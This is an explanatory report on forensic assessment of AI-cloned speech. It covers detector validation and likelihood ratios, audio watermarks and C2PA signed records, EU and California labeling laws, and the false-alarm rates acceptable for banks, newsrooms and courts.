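Malinka and colleagues recommend separate conclusions about the speaker's identity and the recording's origin, human or synthetic. To assess origin, the laboratory first checks whether it has validated a detector for conditions like those of the disputed recording, including language, channel, compression, length and noise. If so, it confirms the detector's accuracy under those conditions and calibrates the score. Otherwise, it must collect genuine and synthetic recordings that resemble the case and validate the detector on them. If it retrains the detector, it needs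 additional recordings for the final test, and if it suspects a partial fake, it must also test short segments. When no representative test is possible, the laboratory should report the origin as inconclusive. Malinka and colleagues did not test this procedure, but it would prevent an examiner from presenting a voice match as proof that a human spoke.

### Features an expert can explain

A likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is, but it doesn't show a court which features of the sound produced the ratio. Yang and colleagues tried to detect clones with features that phoneticians already understand. They mainly measured the formants at the middle of each vowel, which depend on the position of the tongue and lips. An expert could therefore tell a jury that the speaker in the disputed recording pronounces a certain vowel with the tongue further back than the real person does.

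They used genuine speech from six people and more than 250 cloned sentences for each, made with two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI. For each person, they built one statistical model of the real vowels and another of the cloned ones, then calculated a likelihood ratio for every vowel in the test. The vowel in "book" worked best for all six people, with an equal error rate of 4 to 15 percent and a Cllr of 0.21 to 0.44. Average pitch, which is also easy to explain, was nearly useless, with a Cllr of 0.86 to 0.97.

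The researchers also compared genuine recordings of the same person from different sessions, often more than three years apart. The same vowel distinguished one session from another with an equal error rate of 17 to 28 percent. Clones differed from the real voice more than the sessions differed from each other, which supports the method. But real speech changes measurably between sessions, so a difference from the reference recording doesn't prove that a recording is synthetic.

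The method needs about ten minutes each of disputed and reference speech, plus an accurate transcript. A threatening voicemail would usually be far too short. The method also needs examples of the cloned voice, so its accuracy could fall if the forger used a different service from the one that made those examples. Yang and colleagues did not test phone calls and acknowledge that their system would need more work and validation before a court could use its ratios.

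Negroni and colleagues built a more automatic system from five small detectors, each for one known flaw, such as unnatural jumps in pitch or overly smooth sound. They trained each one by adding its flaw to genuine speech, so that developers would know what it detected. The combined system had an equal error rate of 19.8 percent on ASVspoof 2019, where ordinary detectors now achieve less than 1 percent. Some of the flaws had also largely disappeared from the speech of newer generators. A system like this can explain a high score, but a low score may mean only that the forger used a generator that doesn't produce those flaws.

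More explainable methods are currently less accurate or need more speech. An unexplained score with a well-tested likelihood ratio is better evidence than an explanation with an unknown error rate. But an explanation gives the other side something specific to check, such as whether the speaker had a cold or the software measured the wrong vowel.

### Adding witnesses, devices and custody records

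The score is rarely the only evidence about a recording's origin. A court can start with its prior odds and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each further piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR of the first item × LR of the second, given the first

In the messaging example, the score left the probability of a fake at 24 percent. Suppose a witness then testifies that she watched the defendant record the message, and the court thinks this testimony is eight times as likely if the message is genuine as if it is fake. The probability of a fake then falls to about 4 percent. If the witness is the person accused of making the fake, her testimony is almost equally likely either way and should hardly change the probability.

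A laboratory can measure such a ratio for a detector, but nobody can measure one for a witness, and most jurors won't do the calculation. They can still use the formula to check their reasoning, because it requires considering how likely each piece of evidence would be if the recording were fake.

Data from the device can also help. Zotovic and colleagues recommend examining a file's timestamps, location data, software details and device identifiers, and checking its raw bytes for signs of alteration. These methods are older and easier to repeat than AI detection. But discrepancies can have innocent causes, such as copying the file to another system, and a forger with access to the phone may be able to plant convincing data.

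Custody records show who has held a file and when. If the police copied the message from a phone on Monday and kept the copy secure, their records are strong evidence that nobody altered it after Monday. The records don't show whether somebody had put a fake on the phone before the police copied it.

An examiner can compare a disputed clip directly with a trusted recording of the same event, if one exists. *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test* (Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for checking viral clips of speeches that news agencies also recorded. The method aligns the clip with the full recording twice, once assuming the words are unchanged and once allowing for insertions, deletions and replacements. A statistical test determines which alignment fits better. In the experiments, the inserted words were genuine speech from elsewhere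 in the same recording, so a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not have flagged them. The comparison doesn't depend on how convincing a fake sounds, but it can't be made for a private call that nobody else recorded.

### Why two detectors are not two independent witnesses

Suppose a second detector also gives the disputed message a high score, and its likelihood ratio is also 10. The two ratios can be multiplied, for a combined ratio of 100, only if the detectors' scores are independent among synthetic recordings and among genuine ones.

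In the clean test, the first detector put 60 synthetic and 6 genuine recordings in the band, a ratio of 10. If the second detector gives equally incriminating scores to 54 of those 60 and 5 of those 6, the ratio for both results together is 54/5, or 10.8. The second detector adds almost no evidence because it responds to the same recordings as the first.

Detectors often share training data and the large speech model that extracts their features. In *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), scores based on two different speech models had a correlation of 0.971, and adding more models of the same kind mainly duplicated information from the first ones. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two accurate detectors will both give high scores to fakes and low scores to genuine speech. A court mainly needs to know whether the detectors make mistakes on the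 same recordings.

There is evidence that detectors share weaknesses. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, ran genuine speech through neural audio codecs and tested three detectors built on the same speech model. All three became less accurate, entirely because they flagged more genuine speech as synthetic. Even detectors that rely on different features can share a weakness, like the sensitivity to heavy compression that Staněk and colleagues found in all three of theirs. If the disputed message is heavily compressed, three detectors may all give it high scores because of the compression, even if the speech is genuine.

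The solution is to test the detectors together on recordings that match the case and calculate one ratio for the combined result. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) describes a system that combines several scores this way and shows each one, so an analyst can see why two recordings with the same final score differ. The system's equal error rate was 8.4 percent on 4,080 recordings, compared with 6.7 percent for a single strong detector, so combining scores doesn't guarantee a better result.

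If an examiner knows that a detector has already flagged a recording, any suspicion the examiner has comes partly from that score, so examiners should record their own conclusions before seeing the score. If a newsroom sent the recording for analysis only because its own detector had flagged it, the court should not count that first score again as separate evidence that the recording is AI-generated.

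### If the usual answer is "inconclusive"

Few laboratories have test recordings that match a particular case, so examiners who follow this advice may call most recordings inconclusive, leaving courts without help from detectors when they most want it. This objection is fair for a short clip that has passed through several apps and could have come from any generator. But a raw score would not help the court with such a clip either, because nobody would know whether its likelihood ratio was 10 or close to 1.

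Suitable recordings are often easier to obtain for the origin question than for the identity question. The identity question in *Ahmed* called for recordings of dozens of real young Somali-Swedish speakers, which the expert could not generate. To test whether a message is AI-generated, a laboratory can clone the disputed speaker's voice, produce hundreds of test recordings in a day, and send them through the same app or phone line as the message. Genuine speech in a similar style is harder to find. Laboratories could share collections for common conditions, such as mobile calls and voice messages, so that many cases would not need a new collection.

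Speaker recognition offers a precedent for declining to answer. *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, by Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues, describes a system that calibrates each comparison separately and can reject a comparison instead of reporting an unreliable ratio. In the Czech listening test, the two examiners had low confidence in 44 of their 46 wrong answers. Declining to answer when their confidence was low would have prevented those 44 errors, but they would also have given up some correct answers.

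Laboratories should distinguish a weak result from an inconclusive one. A result is weak if a good test gives a ratio such as 1.25, which means that the score barely separates synthetic from genuine speech under those conditions. It is inconclusive if there is no such test, because nobody then knows how to interpret the score. Neither result is evidence that the recording is genuine. Laboratories should also publish how often they decline to answer, because a low error rate means little if they reach a decision in only a third of their cases, as the FBI's voiceprint examiners did.

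## How much do watermarks and signed records add?

A watermark or a signed record can be strong evidence of where a recording came from, but a recording with neither could easily be genuine or synthetic. Detectors look for traces that speech generators leave by accident, while watermarks and signed records help only if someone has deliberately added them.

### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is a pattern, normally too faint for listeners to hear, that one program adds to speech and another can read later. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes AudioSeal, which uses two neural networks, an embedder and a reader. The embedder takes finished speech and produces a very quiet sound wave, which the software adds to the recording. The reader takes any recording and estimates how likely the mark is to be present at each moment.

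Developers train the embedder and reader networks together. They distort the marked speech, with compression or noise for example, before the reader receives it, so the embedder learns to make marks that survive. They also remove the mark from random stretches, which trains the reader to detect where marked speech begins and ends. If a short synthetic insert carries the mark, AudioSeal can therefore locate it in a long genuine recording, which ordinary detectors do badly.

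Many watermarks also contain a short code, such as 16 bits that identify the model. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of audio watermarks, that detection software counts how many bits match the expected code. About half would match by chance, so the software needs a threshold for how many matches count as a detection. If unmarked speech produced random bits, all 16 would match in 1 in 65,536 recordings. Accepting one wrong bit would allow the software to detect some damaged watermarks it would otherwise miss, but would raise the false detection rate to about 1 in 3,900.

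A detected watermark means the audio probably went through software that adds it, but doesn't show who used the software or whether they meant to deceive anyone.

### How a signed record works

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* uses a phone photo as its example, but the process is the same for audio. The device calculates a hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash with a digital signature linked to the device's manufacturer, and stores the hash and signature in the file. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed record, which refers to the earlier one.

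To check the file, a program recalculates the hash and tests the signature. It can also look up the signer on a list of trusted signers. *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) describes this lookup in Google's checking software.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the content is true. A voice recorder would sign whatever reached its microphone, including a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. If a newsroom signs a leaked file that arrived without a record, the newsroom's signature does not show what happened to the file earlier.

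Signed times can be useful too. Google (2025) describes how its Pixel phones can sign the time of a photo without an internet connection, using a clock that the user can't change. If a voice recorder did the same, a signed time from before a speech generator existed would rule out that generator as the source of the recording.

Wen and colleagues note that ordinary processing can strip a signed record from an audio file, whereas a watermark is part of the sound. Even if the record survived, recompression would change the audio, so the hash in the record would no longer match it.

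### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

Suppose that 30 percent of synthetic speech carries a readable watermark, and that the reader wrongly finds one in 1 of every 10,000 genuine recordings. The likelihood ratios for synthetic origin are then:

- mark found: 0.30 ÷ 0.0001 = 3,000
- no mark found: 0.70 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 0.7

In the earlier example of a disputed voice message, the other evidence put the probability of a fake at 20 percent. Finding a watermark would raise that to 99.9 percent. Finding none would lower it only to about 15 percent, because most synthetic speech in this example has no watermark either.

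Both ratios depend on assumptions that may not hold in a dispute:

| Synthetic speech with a readable mark | Genuine recordings with a mark | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 10,000, by accident | 3,000 | 0.70 |
| 3%, because forgers avoid tools that add marks | 1 in 10,000, by accident | 300 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 1 in 10,000 by accident, plus 1 in 1,000 forged | about 270 | 0.70 |
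| 90% | 1 in 10,000, by accident | 9,000 | 0.10 |

The bottom row shows that a missing mark could become useful evidence that a recording is genuine if nearly all synthetic speech carried one. But the relevant figure is the share of marked recordings among the fakes that somebody might have made in this case, and a forger can choose a tool that doesn't add marks.

Measuring the false detection rate also requires a large test. If a reader finds no marks in 1,000 unmarked recordings, its true false detection rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would need to test about 30,000 unmarked recordings without a false detection. The two 2026 studies described below used a much looser threshold, with a false detection rate of 1 in 100. At that threshold, detecting a mark could give a ratio of at most 100, even if all synthetic speech carried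 the mark and the mark always survived.

### How well watermarks survive

Ordinary compression does little damage to the best watermarks, but newer kinds of processing often erase them. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested two established watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, and a new system on 1,000 clips. The table shows how often each reader found the mark.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | New system |
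|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 compression, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus compression, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| A neural codec at 8 kilobits per second | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| A neural codec at 1.9 kilobits per second | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 21.9% |

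A result near 1 percent means the mark was effectively gone, because the readers also detected marks in 1 percent of unmarked clips. A neural codec with a low bit rate has little room for details that don't affect how the speech sounds, such as an inaudible mark. If internet calling services adopt these codecs, as King thinks they may, marks could disappear without anyone trying to remove them.

The new system did better because its developers trained it with two efficient neural codecs. But it was much worse than the older systems at surviving echo, and it missed 3 percent of marks even in unprocessed clips.

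Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, also trained a watermark to survive a neural codec. After processing by three neural codecs, five earlier watermarks had F1 scores of at most 0.25, while the new one scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Noise-removal software, which is common in video calls, almost completely erased AudioSeal's mark, but the new watermark scored at least 0.94. Better training can prevent much of this damage, but Chernin and Fetaya did not test re-recording through a loudspeaker.

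Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, including playback in a real room. None survived all 22. With the microphone half a meter from the loudspeaker, most of the recovered codes were close to random, and at five meters none was reliable. They used only five recordings per watermark, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that simulated echo is a poor substitute for a real room. WavMark, for example, survived all of Juvela's simulated echo but became unreliable at two and a half meters in the real room.

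People can also remove watermarks deliberately. Wen and colleagues found that a simple change to the sound could bring every watermark they tested close to random while keeping the audio quality high. Voice conversion had a similar effect on all seven watermarks they tried it on. A company that improves its watermark can't update the marks in recordings people have already downloaded.

### Marks on genuine speech

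A forged watermark could make a genuine recording look synthetic. Several watermarking programs are public, and anyone can run them on a recording of a real person, as Müller and Debus did in their test of a commercial detector. They also cite research in which attackers replaced a legitimate watermark with a forged one almost every time. The accidental false detection rate doesn't include such forgeries, so a watermark reader that is almost never wrong in ordinary tests could still help a politician disown a real recording.

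A company could make forgery harder by keeping the software that embeds its watermark secret. It could also keep the software that reads the watermark secret, so that forgers couldn't use it to check their work, but then courts and journalists would have to rely on the company to read the mark. Signed records avoid much of this problem because anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can create one. Anyone who stole the key could still sign fakes.

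Some people may also mark their own genuine speech, hoping that clones of their voice will inherit the mark. Wen and colleagues found that this worked for one watermark, Timbre, when they trained a speech generator on marked recordings. It failed for every watermark when the generator cloned a voice from a sample without further training. If this practice spread, anyone checking a recording for watermarks would have to distinguish marks that identify speech as synthetic from marks that identify a person's voice.

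The safest check is to compare the recording with an earlier copy. If a copy from before the dispute has no watermark and the disputed one does, somebody probably added it later. Without an earlier copy, an examiner should report which watermark the watermark-reading software found and whether the public can add it.

### Who marks and signs audio in 2026

Several large companies now use one or both methods. Chatterbox, an open-source speech generator from Resemble AI, watermarks its output by default. ElevenLabs, a commercial platform, also uses watermarks, according to Müller and Debus. Resemble AI announced in May 2026 that it could issue C2PA records (*C2PA content credentials in watermark detection*, 2026). A month later, it reported that its watermarking product could sign output and read SynthID, Google's watermark (*C2PA signing and SynthID detection*, 2026).

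Hanna reports that nearly 40 Google products use C2PA and have together handled tens of billions of AI-generated files. That total includes audio, but Hanna gives no separate figure for it. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated that they will adopt the standard. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026).

Signing at the moment of recording seems more advanced for photos than for sound. Google's announcement about Pixel phones, for example, covers photos rather than voice recordings.

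None of these announcements gives the share of synthetic speech that carries a readable mark, so the 30 percent in the example is an assumption. The share among deliberate fakes is probably lower. Müller and Debus switched off the built-in watermarks when they generated speech with open systems, and a forger could do the same.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market four more months, until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

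The EU's marking requirement has exceptions for authorized crime detection and for editing tools that don't substantially change the original, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). A program that only cleans up a genuine recording may therefore not have to mark it. The site also reports that the EU is still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection.

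Article 50 also requires organizations that use AI to make deepfakes to label them. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) introduces a voluntary code for meeting both duties. According to *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (Jones Day, 2026), the code calls for companies to combine at least two marking techniques where necessary, such as a watermark and a signed record, because no single technique is good enough yet. Companies should also offer a way to detect their marks. Combining techniques is sensible for audio because a watermark may survive processing that destroys a signed record, while a signature is much harder to forge.

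California postponed its AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the law covers publicly accessible generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in synthetic audio, images and video, and let users add a visible or audible one. They must also provide a free detection tool, according to the National Law Review.

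Two further duties come later. BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summarizes them:

- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check whether content carries provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new recording devices must give users the option of adding a hidden disclosure to what they record. The National Law Review lists voice recorders among the devices covered.

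These laws should increase the share of ordinary synthetic speech that carries a mark. They will have less effect on forgers, who can use a small service, an older copy of an open system, or a tool from a company that ignores the law.

### Whether provenance could replace detection

As synthetic speech improves, detectors may have fewer traces to find, but more natural speech doesn't make a digital signature easier to forge. This is a good argument for relying on provenance instead of detectors. If most recorders signed their files, a newsroom could verify many genuine recordings without analyzing the sound.

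Treating unsigned recordings as fake would punish people for their equipment or for protecting themselves. A cassette from 1998 has no signed record because recorders then couldn't make one. Someone secretly recording a violent partner may have only an old phone, and a whistleblower may remove the record because it could identify the device. C2PA (2025) itself describes the standard as opt-in and says it should respect privacy and human rights.

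This danger could grow as signing becomes more common. Suppose that recorders sign 5 percent of genuine recordings and that fakes never carry a valid recorder's signature. A missing signature is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording. If recorders signed 90 percent of genuine recordings, this likelihood ratio would be 1/0.10, or 10. But for the cassette it would still be 1, because neither a genuine 1998 recording nor a fake of one would have a signature. An institution should ask how often genuine recordings of the same age and kind carry a signed record, and whether the file passed through an app that removes it. The owner can still offer the original device, witnesses and custody records as evidence.

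Despite their weaknesses, detectors will still be needed for recordings that have neither a watermark nor a signed record. Google, which helps to run C2PA, acknowledges that signed records are not the only solution. Müller and Debus recommend checking provenance separately from detection. But the two checks don't provide independent evidence if the detector has learned to treat watermarks as a sign of synthesis, as theirs had. A forged watermark on a genuine recording would then pass the watermark check and also raise the detector's score.

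## How low must the error rate be for each kind of decision?

A detector's acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on what share of the recordings are synthetic. In the examples below, a civil court could use a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 11 percent. A bank that freezes accounts, or a criminal court that convicts somebody of making a fake, would need a rate below about 0.1 percent.

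### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that p is the probability that a recording is synthetic, given all the evidence. If the user treats it as synthetic, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If the user treats it as genuine, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Treating it as synthetic is therefore the cheaper choice when

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

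The left side is the odds that the recording is synthetic. If a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a miss, those odds must be above 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. If the two errors are equally harmful, any probability above 50 percent is enough. The harm from an error is how much worse the wrong choice turns out than the right one would have, and it can include financial losses and effects on other people.

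The odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the detector's result, so

likelihood ratio needed = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ prior odds

*Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for speech detectors. Lawyers use similar rules without the notation. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal standards amount to acting only when the likelihood ratio is above some critical value.

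Many detectors report only whether a recording's score is above a threshold. The likelihood ratio of such a flag is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector flags, divided by the share of genuine recordings that it flags. A detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has a ratio of 95. Halving its false-alarm rate would double the ratio, while catching every fake would raise it only to 100. The ratio is an average over all flagged recordings, and a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than a very high one.

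Xiao and colleagues also explain that, if both kinds of error are equally harmful and the scores are well calibrated, the equal error rate is the highest average error rate a user could face, whatever the mix of genuine and synthetic recordings. At the equal-error threshold, the average error rate is the same for every mix, but a user who knows the mix can often do better by moving the threshold. The user's own mix may also be far from the worst case. If only 1 call in 10,000 is synthetic, a bank that treats every call as genuine is wrong 0.01 percent of the time.

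People who design tests of detectors also have to choose costs and priors. *t-DCF* (2018), which introduced a cost measure for voice authentication, acknowledges that these values are partly arbitrary and gives 1 fake in 1,000 attempts as an example for banking. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) also assumes that most callers to a bank are genuine, and warns that its assumed proportions need not match the test data. Wang and colleagues' assumptions for ASVspoof 5, described earlier, require a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and *QBFF* (2026) still uses them. With the same costs but 1 fake in 1,000, the required ratio would be 100, so the detector that wins the competition may not be the best one for a bank.

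### How base rates change the meaning of a flag

The table compares the results of two uses of the detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A call center runs it on every call, while fact-checkers run it only on disputed recordings.

| | All calls | Disputed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic recordings among them | 100 | 300 |
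| Synthetic recordings flagged | 95 | 285 |
| Genuine recordings flagged | 9,999 | 7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 98% |

More than 99 percent of the call center's flags are wrong because nearly all of its callers are genuine. Overall accuracy is misleading here, since the detector classifies 99 percent of the calls correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time.

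Figures for real calls are scarce and come mainly from vendors. According to Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), one in every 599 calls to its customers' call centers in 2024 was a fraud attempt, and 0.9 percent of confirmed fraud involved machine-generated voices, a category that includes replayed recordings. That implies about 15 such calls in a million. Pindrop later reported that AI-driven fraud had grown by more than 1,200 percent in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service*. If these calls grew as fast, there were about 200 in a million by then, so 100 in a million is a reasonable guess.

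Pindrop also classified 0.33 percent of calls in 2024 as synthetic, or 3,300 in a million. Most of these were evidently not confirmed frauds. The company notes that people with disabilities may use synthetic voices, and that AI assistants have begun making calls for customers. Some of the 3,300 may also have been false alarms, since a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.33 percent would flag that many calls even if every caller were human.

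Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to flag suspicious recordings for further checks, not as the main barrier for payments or other high-stakes decisions. Base rates are a strong reason to agree, at least when fakes are rare. A flag that is right 1 percent of the time can justify a phone call but not much more.

### Required error rates for five decisions

The table applies the cost rule to five decisions. The last column assumes the detector catches 95 percent of fakes. The costs and prior probabilities are illustrative, and an institution should replace them with its own.

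| Decision | Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss | Probability of a fake before the detector's result | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank calls a customer back | 1/200 | 100 in a million | 50 | 1.9% |
| Bank freezes an account | 1/10 | 100 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Newsroom or election authority calls a recording fake | 20 | 30% | 47 | 2.0% |
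| Civil court finds a recording fake | 1 | 10% | 9 | 11% |
| Criminal court convicts someone of making a fake | 10 | 1% | 990 | 0.1% |

### A bank that calls the customer back

When a caller asks for a transfer and the detector flags the call, the bank can pause the transfer and phone the customer at the number on file. Pindrop estimates that saving 26 seconds per call is worth $4.1 million a year to a center with 10 million calls, which implies that an agent's time costs about a dollar a minute. A five-minute call-back would then cost about $5, plus a modest allowance of $5 for the customer's time and annoyance. Suppose a missed fake costs $2,000, close to the $1,900 that an impostor tried to transfer in one of Pindrop's cases.

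The cost ratio is then 1 to 200, and the bank needs a likelihood ratio of 50. The detector's ratio of 95 exceeds that, even though nearly all its flags are wrong. In a million calls, the unnecessary call-backs cost about $100,000 and the 95 fakes caught save $190,000. Pindrop's figure of 3,300 synthetic calls in a million would reduce the benefit, because the detector would correctly flag many harmless callers as synthetic. Counting those callers as genuine customers lowers the ratio to about 73, which is still high enough.

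The result is sensitive to the other assumptions. With the 15 fraudulent calls in a million implied by Pindrop's 2024 data, the bank would need a ratio of about 330, and the call-backs would cost more than they saved. They would break even at about 53 fraudulent calls in a million. The result also depends on what the bank does after a flag. In Pindrop's analysis of 2,490 fraud calls, fraudsters passed security questions 53 percent of the time. If the bank relied on such questions instead of calling back, each flag would prevent less than half as much fraud, and the ratio needed would rise to about 106, slightly more than the detector achieves.

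A bank that counted only its own expenses would ignore the customer's $5 and accept a ratio of 25, so it would interrupt more genuine callers. If it did not refund fraud victims, it would instead be tempted to save money on call-backs and let customers bear the losses. The rule should therefore include customers' costs.

Freezing an account is much more disruptive. If a wrongly frozen account costs the customer and the bank $200 in missed payments, complaints and lost business, the ratio needed rises to 1,000. The bank could still use the detector to decide which customers to call back, and freeze an account only if the call confirms the suspicion.

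Other call centers would need different error rates. According to Pindrop, insurers receive a fraudulent call about a seventh as often as banks do, but the average amount at risk is 20 times as high. If the same share of fraud involves synthetic speech and a call-back costs the same, an insurer needs only about a third of the bank's likelihood ratio, so it can accept more false alarms even though fraud is rarer.

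Call-backs also do little harm because they are not the final decision. Kaplow observes that the evidence needed for a preliminary step can depend on what the next step might reveal. A moderately suspicious call may deserve a call-back if one question to the customer would settle the matter, while a more suspicious one may not if the bank has no way to learn more.

### A newsroom or election authority that calls a recording fake

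A newsroom can describe a recording as unverified instead of calling it fake. The harm of a false alarm is therefore the extra harm done by calling a genuine recording fake rather than unverified. The public loses true information, the person who released the recording looks like a forger, and the newsroom loses credibility. A miss leaves a fake labeled unverified, which harms the person it imitates and any voters who believe it. If a false alarm is 20 times as harmful as a miss, the newsroom should be at least 95 percent sure that a recording is fake before saying so.

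The assumption that 30 percent of disputed recordings are synthetic is a guess. Of the media files users uploaded to Pindrop's service around the 2024 US election, the company classified 40 percent as deepfakes, 45 percent as genuine, and the rest as undetermined. But people upload files they already suspect, and the detector's errors affect the percentages.

If the prior probability of a fake is 30 percent, the newsroom needs a false-alarm rate below about 2 percent. If the recording came from a trusted reporter and that probability was only 5 percent, the limit would be 0.25 percent. The limit would also fall if the forger had tested the recording against detectors. At a 30 percent prior, it would be about 1.1 percent if the detector caught only half of such fakes.

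If a skilled forger reduced the detector's catch rate from 95 to 50 percent, the share of unflagged disputed recordings that are synthetic would also rise, from about 2 percent to 18 percent. A newsroom would then have no good reason to call a recording genuine just because the detector had not flagged it.

Just before a vote, an election authority should accept weaker evidence only if a miss has become more harmful relative to a false alarm. The pressure it may feel to decide faster does not by itself lower the standard. Neither mistake can be corrected in time, but if both become twice as harmful, the ratio of their harms stays the same.

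### A civil court that decides whether a recording is authentic

In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. This standard, the preponderance of the evidence, treats a mistake against either side as equally bad. Suppose a company sues over a voice message in which a supplier seems to agree to a price, and the supplier says the message is a clone. If a detector flags a real message as a clone, the company loses its claim, and if it misses a clone, the supplier has to honor a promise it never made.

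Parties have an incentive to dispute genuine recordings that hurt them, so we assume that the other evidence leaves a 10 percent probability of a fake. A likelihood ratio above 9 would then be enough to find the message synthetic, and the detector could have a false-alarm rate as high as 11 percent. At that rate, almost half of these findings would be wrong. The civil standard allows this because finding the same messages genuine would be wrong slightly more often.

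The supplier may also accuse the company of fraud. Many US states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of how judges express standards of proof as percentages. If that standard means a probability of 75 percent, the required ratio is 27 and the false-alarm limit falls to 3.5 percent. A court could therefore reasonably decline to rely on the message without finding that anybody forged it.

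Kaplow criticizes conventional standards of proof for ignoring how rulings affect people's behavior. The criticism applies here because rulings can change the share of fakes. Forgery becomes more rewarding if courts readily accept recordings, and more people will deny what they really said if courts readily reject them. The cost rule does not account for these effects unless the user adds them to the costs.

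### A criminal court that relies on a detector

Suppose prosecutors accuse a man of cloning an executive's voice to order a payment, and he says the executive really made the call. A false alarm could send him to prison for a crime that never happened, while a miss could free a guilty man and leave the company with the loss. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives the probability needed for a conviction from the severity of the undeserved punishment. If three years in prison count as one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder has a severity of 10, which gives a threshold of 91 percent. The same scale gives only 57 percent for theft, which shows how much the threshold depends on the way one measures severity.

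If the cost ratio is 10 and the prior odds that the call was synthetic are 1 to 99, the court needs a likelihood ratio of 990, which few tests could support. Günther would instead choose a prior that expresses the presumption of innocence. If conviction requires a 91 percent probability of guilt, he would start at 9 percent, and the evidence as a whole would need a likelihood ratio of 100. Applied to whether this call was synthetic, his prior would allow a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

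This tenfold difference comes entirely from the prior. In Günther's example, raising the prior from 12 to 13 percent raises the final probability of guilt from 84 to 91 percent, enough to cross a 90 percent threshold. An expert should therefore show the court the result for several priors and not present any one required error rate as the legal standard.

Proving that the call was synthetic also does not prove that the defendant made it. If a court were 91 percent sure of each of these facts, and the uncertainties were independent, it would be only 83 percent sure of both. When guilt depends on several facts, the probability of each one has to be higher than the threshold for conviction.

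When the prosecution relies on a recording as genuine, a miss is the more serious error. If the main evidence is a recorded confession that the defendant says is a clone, a miss could lead to an innocent person's conviction. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the court should not rely on the confession when the probability that it is fake is above about 9 percent. If that probability is 30 percent before the detector's result, an unflagged recording becomes acceptable only if the detector misses less than about 23 percent of comparable fakes. A low false-alarm rate hardly helps here, and the court needs evidence of a low miss rate.

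### How many recordings it takes to show a low error rate

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is r, the probability of testing n independent genuine recordings without a false alarm is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so the upper limit of the rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have more than 30 cases.

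For the criminal example, the detector would have to process about 3,100 genuine recordings without a false alarm. With one false alarm, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n and the test needs about 4,900 recordings; with two, it needs about 6,600. The newsroom and the bank's call-backs require about 150 or 160 recordings without an error, and the civil court about 30. These are minimums, since the laboratory must also test enough synthetic recordings to measure the catch rate.

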